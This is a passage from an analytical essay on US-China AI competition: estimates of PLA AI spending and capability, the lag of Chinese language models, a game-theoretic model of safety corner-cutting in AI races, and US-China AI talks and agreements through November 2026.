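| Acharya and Arnold | 2018 | Government AI research, civilian and military | $2.0–8.4 billion |
| Acharya and Arnold, military part | 2018 | Military AI research | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Colvin and colleagues | 2018 | Non-defence AI research in three programmes | At least $138 million |
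| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 2020 | Military purchases of AI-related equipment | Over $1.6 billion a year |

All of these figures predate ChatGPT and the American chip controls of 2022, and the PLA may be spending far more on AI now. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China did not include an updated figure. CSET's 2021 minimum is higher than its 2019 minimum, but the earlier figure is for research and the later one is for equipment, so the increase does not show a trend.

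### What the PLA can do

American accounts of Chinese capability draw on plans, requests for proposals, contracts and weapons on display, which are very different kinds of evidence. Plans show what leaders want. In October 2017 Liu Guozhi, then head of the commission that sponsors the Special Zone, called AI a "rare strategic opportunity" for China to overtake its rivals. Kania quoted Liu in her 2019 testimony, along with a PLA textbook that made a similar argument, but added that it was too early to say the PLA had a formal doctrine on AI and autonomy. Much American writing on intelligentization relies on sources like these, and it is reasonable to use them to predict where money will go.

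Requests for proposals show the PLA's priorities and the gaps it is trying to fill, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and found interest in AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. The range of requests is good evidence that the PLA is serious about AI across its forces. But a military that asks industry for a targeting system usually doesn't yet have one it is satisfied with, so the requests don't show what the PLA can already do.

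Contract awards come closer to measuring capability, since they cover equipment that the PLA "ostensibly received". In 2020 the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare and autonomous vehicle navigation. Fedasiuk told reporters and followers that purchases included systems to track US Navy ships and to wargame operations against Taiwan. These contracts are evidence that Chinese military AI goes beyond slogans, but they don't show that the equipment worked, that units trained with it, or that it could withstand jamming.

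The supplier data also bear on the dispute over how well military-civil fusion works, because they show that the PLA can buy commercial AI. Most of the AI suppliers in the 2020 contracts were private technology companies founded after 2010. CSET's 2025 study of awards from 2023 and 2024 again found many young private firms alongside the state-owned defence groups. How much the PLA gains depends on whether it can integrate many small purchases into very unevenly equipped forces. Dean Cheng, a PLA specialist quoted by Fedasiuk and colleagues, observed that some units had drones and networked sensors while others were still replacing towed artillery.

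Chinese military authors have similar worries. In 2024 CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that their authors saw problems with military data, sensors, communications networks and testing, and doubted whether AI systems could be trusted in combat. The articles may overstate these problems, because officers who want a bigger budget have a reason to dwell on shortcomings and cannot discuss secret successes in an open journal. But their complaints are consistent with the Pentagon's cautious reading of the AI on display at Zhuhai. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so neither view can be checked against its recent performance in battle.

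### The gap in civilian models

In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Americans overrated Chinese AI. They disputed the claim that regulating AI in the United States would give China the lead. They argued that Chinese large language models trailed American ones and depended heavily on foreign research and hardware, and that censorship and chip controls would hold them back further.

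The 2023 article was right that American developers were ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that they had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. But seven months is a short lead, which makes "illusion" look too strong. Chinese developers kept pace with a fast-moving frontier despite the chip controls. The article is now out of date as evidence that China is not a serious competitor in language models.

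The estimate compares only models that companies have released, so it leaves out unreleased systems on both sides. It is also a poor measure of the military balance. A language model seven months behind may be adequate for sorting intelligence reports or drafting propaganda, and a better one is not enough to find a submarine. The PLA's data, sensors and networks may limit it more than the quality of the models it can get.

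### Could secrecy hide a larger effort?

Critics usually object that low estimates miss what China hides. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to the Review Commission, warned that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". About a quarter of the notices in CSET's 2020 collection were classified, and the most sensitive projects may never appear on a procurement site. This is a good reason to treat $1.6 billion as a minimum.

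It is a weaker reason to believe in a very large research budget. Acharya and Arnold had already assigned all unexplained spending in the science accounts to the military. For the total to be tens of billions of dollars rather than $2.7 billion, the PLA would have to devote most of its research to AI, even though it also has missiles, ships, aircraft and satellites to develop, or China would have to hide a great deal of money outside those accounts. Either is possible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

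The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) argued instead that all AI is military AI, so a separate military budget means little. The argument has some merit. In 2018 Kania described a joint laboratory in which Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, worked with a state-owned defence conglomerate on AI for military command. Baidu's research budget was about $2 billion in 2017, and a military project that drew on that research could gain far more than the PLA paid for. But if Baidu's research counts as Chinese military AI, then the research of Google and Microsoft, which also work for the Pentagon, must count as American military AI, and the comparison no longer favours China.

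All of these methods could miss the Special Zone. CSET's procurement studies would miss a research grant to a civilian university because it is not an equipment contract. In the finance ministry's accounts, the same grant might be part of the unexplained money, part of an ordinary research line, or absent if the PLA paid for it from the defence budget. A keyword search for AI will not find a grant whose title the university has masked.

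## Does describing AI as a race weaken cooperation on safety?

China can be a serious competitor in AI without the competition being a race that one side must win. The Trump administration has adopted the race framing, calling its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compared this approach to the Cold War contests in space and nuclear weapons.

Critics claim that describing AI as a race leads developers to cut safety work, makes agreements with China harder to reach, and brings about the race it describes. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, a company could skip safety tests because of a domestic competitor even while American and Chinese diplomats got on well.

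Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced plans to lead the world in AI. But they warned that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely.

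### Do developers cut corners?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, accepts the safety argument but rejects the term "arms race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two rivals raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent. AI research made up only about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal 2020, far too little to drive such rapid growth.

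Scharre thought a better description was "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds. This could happen as states try to fight faster. Robert Work, later vice chair of the NSCAI, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster than American forces, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, until commanders could no longer control a battle.

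A military that expects its rival to field a system soon may field its own before testing it fully. Since this decision depends on what the military believes about its rival, an exaggerated account of Chinese progress could encourage dangerous haste. Scharre therefore advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race".

Scharre's best-documented example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that a military will skip tests when in a hurry. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is only indirect evidence about the effects of fearing China. Scharre also pointed out that armed forces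 have strong reasons to want weapons that work and stay under control.

AI companies may be in a hurry for reasons that have little to do with China. In a passage apparently from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to human-level AI is mainly between companies based in the United States. If so, those companies would still rush even if American officials never mentioned China.

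Describing AI as a race could weaken safety work by giving companies an argument against regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". These statements are direct evidence that people use the race to oppose safety rules. They don't show that the rules would have passed without the race argument, because companies also oppose regulation on grounds of cost.

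### A model of the trade-off

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a short mathematical model to explain why teams competing to build the first powerful AI might cut corners on safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

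A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams compete, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, so its expected payoff also rises by about 0.01. The cut adds a 0.01 chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so this risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has an incentive to cut safety, and so does its rival.

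Both teams keep cutting safety until s = 0.5. At that point winning is worth only half as much, so a team would lose at least as much as it gained from a further cut. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and both teams are worse off than if they had both stayed at complete safety. With n teams, the general result for this case is s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

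| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes every case in the model safer. Race framing could push enmity, e, towards 1 if politicians persuade people that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. But Armstrong and colleagues took e as given and did not study whether speeches change it. They also assumed that there is a single winner, that precautions always slow a team down and that the teams cannot make a deal. Real developers release many systems and can sometimes fix their mistakes, and customers may pay more for a reliable product. The model's percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

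### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of an American lead can use the same model to argue their case. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, rising to 0.8 if its lead grows to 0.4. A country that is comfortably ahead has room to be careful, which a country that has just been overtaken may feel it lacks.

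A policy that lengthens the lead may also increase enmity. If enmity (e) rises to 1 while the lead grows to 0.4, safety falls to 0.4. Export controls could plausibly have both effects, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a version of the argument in November 2026, when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a reasonable case for having better defensive tools than an attacker, but it is a different argument from saying that the leader will use its spare time to test its own models. Cruz and Andreessen used the lead to argue against rules that would require extra care. Chinese models also trail by only about seven months on average,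 which leaves little time for such testing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would defeat its own purpose. The usual reason to race is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival that cares about its survival has reason to stop the winner, by force if necessary. A rushed project is also more likely to lose control of its AI. The argument is persuasive against an all-out race for a decisive weapon, but less so against trying to stay a few months ahead in ordinary commercial AI, which a rival can tolerate.

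### Does the framing make agreements harder?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the arms race narrative has reduced international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". On this reasoning, a government that believes it must win will treat any limit as a concession and suspect that its rival wants it in order to catch up. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding made a related argument in their 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article "Beyond the AI Arms Race", which warned against the zero-sum assumption that whatever China gains in AI, the United States must lose.

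Agreements may also be weak because neither side can check whether the other is keeping its word. An inspector can count missiles and ships, but AI is software that runs on ordinary computers, and a military can copy it or change its purpose without anyone outside noticing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) concludes that traditional arms control suits general AI poorly. This problem would remain even if both governments stopped talking about a race, but the framing could make it worse, since a suspicious government will want more proof.

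The NSCAI shows that a body can describe AI as a race and still favour talks. Its 2021 final report insisted that the United States must win the AI competition, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify one. But it proposed that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also called for a dialogue with China on how AI might affect stability in a crisis. According to Scharre, the commissioners expected Russia and China to field poorly tested systems and wanted American officials to stress that such systems could cause unintended escalation.

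These proposals rested on the idea that rivals share some dangers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while still building weapons against each other. Pascal and Hwang (2019) similarly recommended a mix of competition and cooperation on AI instead of an arms race approach.

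### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", arguing that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win and that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. British experts gave a similar warning in a collection of essays from the University of Cambridge, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

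One objection is that China competes whatever Washington says. In 2017, PLA leaders were already calling AI a chance to overtake their rivals, which is good evidence that China wants military AI for its own reasons. But it doesn't show that China is racing to build superintelligence, the narrower claim that Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes.

American policy has clearly affected Chinese behaviour in at least one area, since the chip controls gave China a strong reason to build its own semiconductor industry. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip as they tried to develop their own chips. But the controls would have had much the same effect however American officials had described them. Showing that the rhetoric itself changed Chinese policy would require records of how Chinese leaders reached their decisions, and those are not public.

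### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

The chip dispute probably explains more of this outcome than race framing does, because the Chinese delegation complained about it directly. Taiwan was also an obstacle to broader security talks. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Race framing may have contributed indirectly by making officials more willing to restrict chips, but the stated reason for the controls was military.

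Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the NSCAI had proposed. The rivalry had not eased, and about two weeks later the United States tightened its chip controls again. The two leaders could agree because neither government wanted to let a machine launch its missiles, and because the statement required no inspections. Their agreement shows that narrow cooperation is possible during intense competition, but because it required so little of either side, it is weak evidence about whether they could agree to major concessions.

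### Official and unofficial contacts since 2025

The critics' clearest example is the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. US vice president JD Vance said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States then declined to sign a declaration that China had signed. Vance's speech suggests that race framing played a part. But Britain also refused to sign, without taking the same position on safety, and the Trump administration would have disliked the declaration's language on inclusive and sustainable AI anyway.

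Chinese and American scientists kept talking about AI safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading Chinese and Western researchers, held a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the same month that the White House published "Winning the AI Race". Such contacts let the two countries' scientists exchange technical ideas when officials are not meeting, though the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

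Official talks resumed in earnest in 2026. Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside trade that September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

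ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the most direct evidence that race framing limits what the United States will agree to, since the president himself cited the American lead as his reason. He may have been thinking of rules for American companies as much as of a deal with China. Either way, he accepted the dialogue and the incident channel. Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

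In November the two governments again cooperated while competing. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies could rent. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the chip dispute nor describing AI as a race, which Bessent himself was doing that week, prevented this agreement. Less hostile governments might have agreed to more, or sooner, but there is no comparable period without the rivalry to test that against.

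The scope of the Shenzhen agreement is uncertain. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a difference that matters for a drone that chooses its own target. The incident channel is also vague. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
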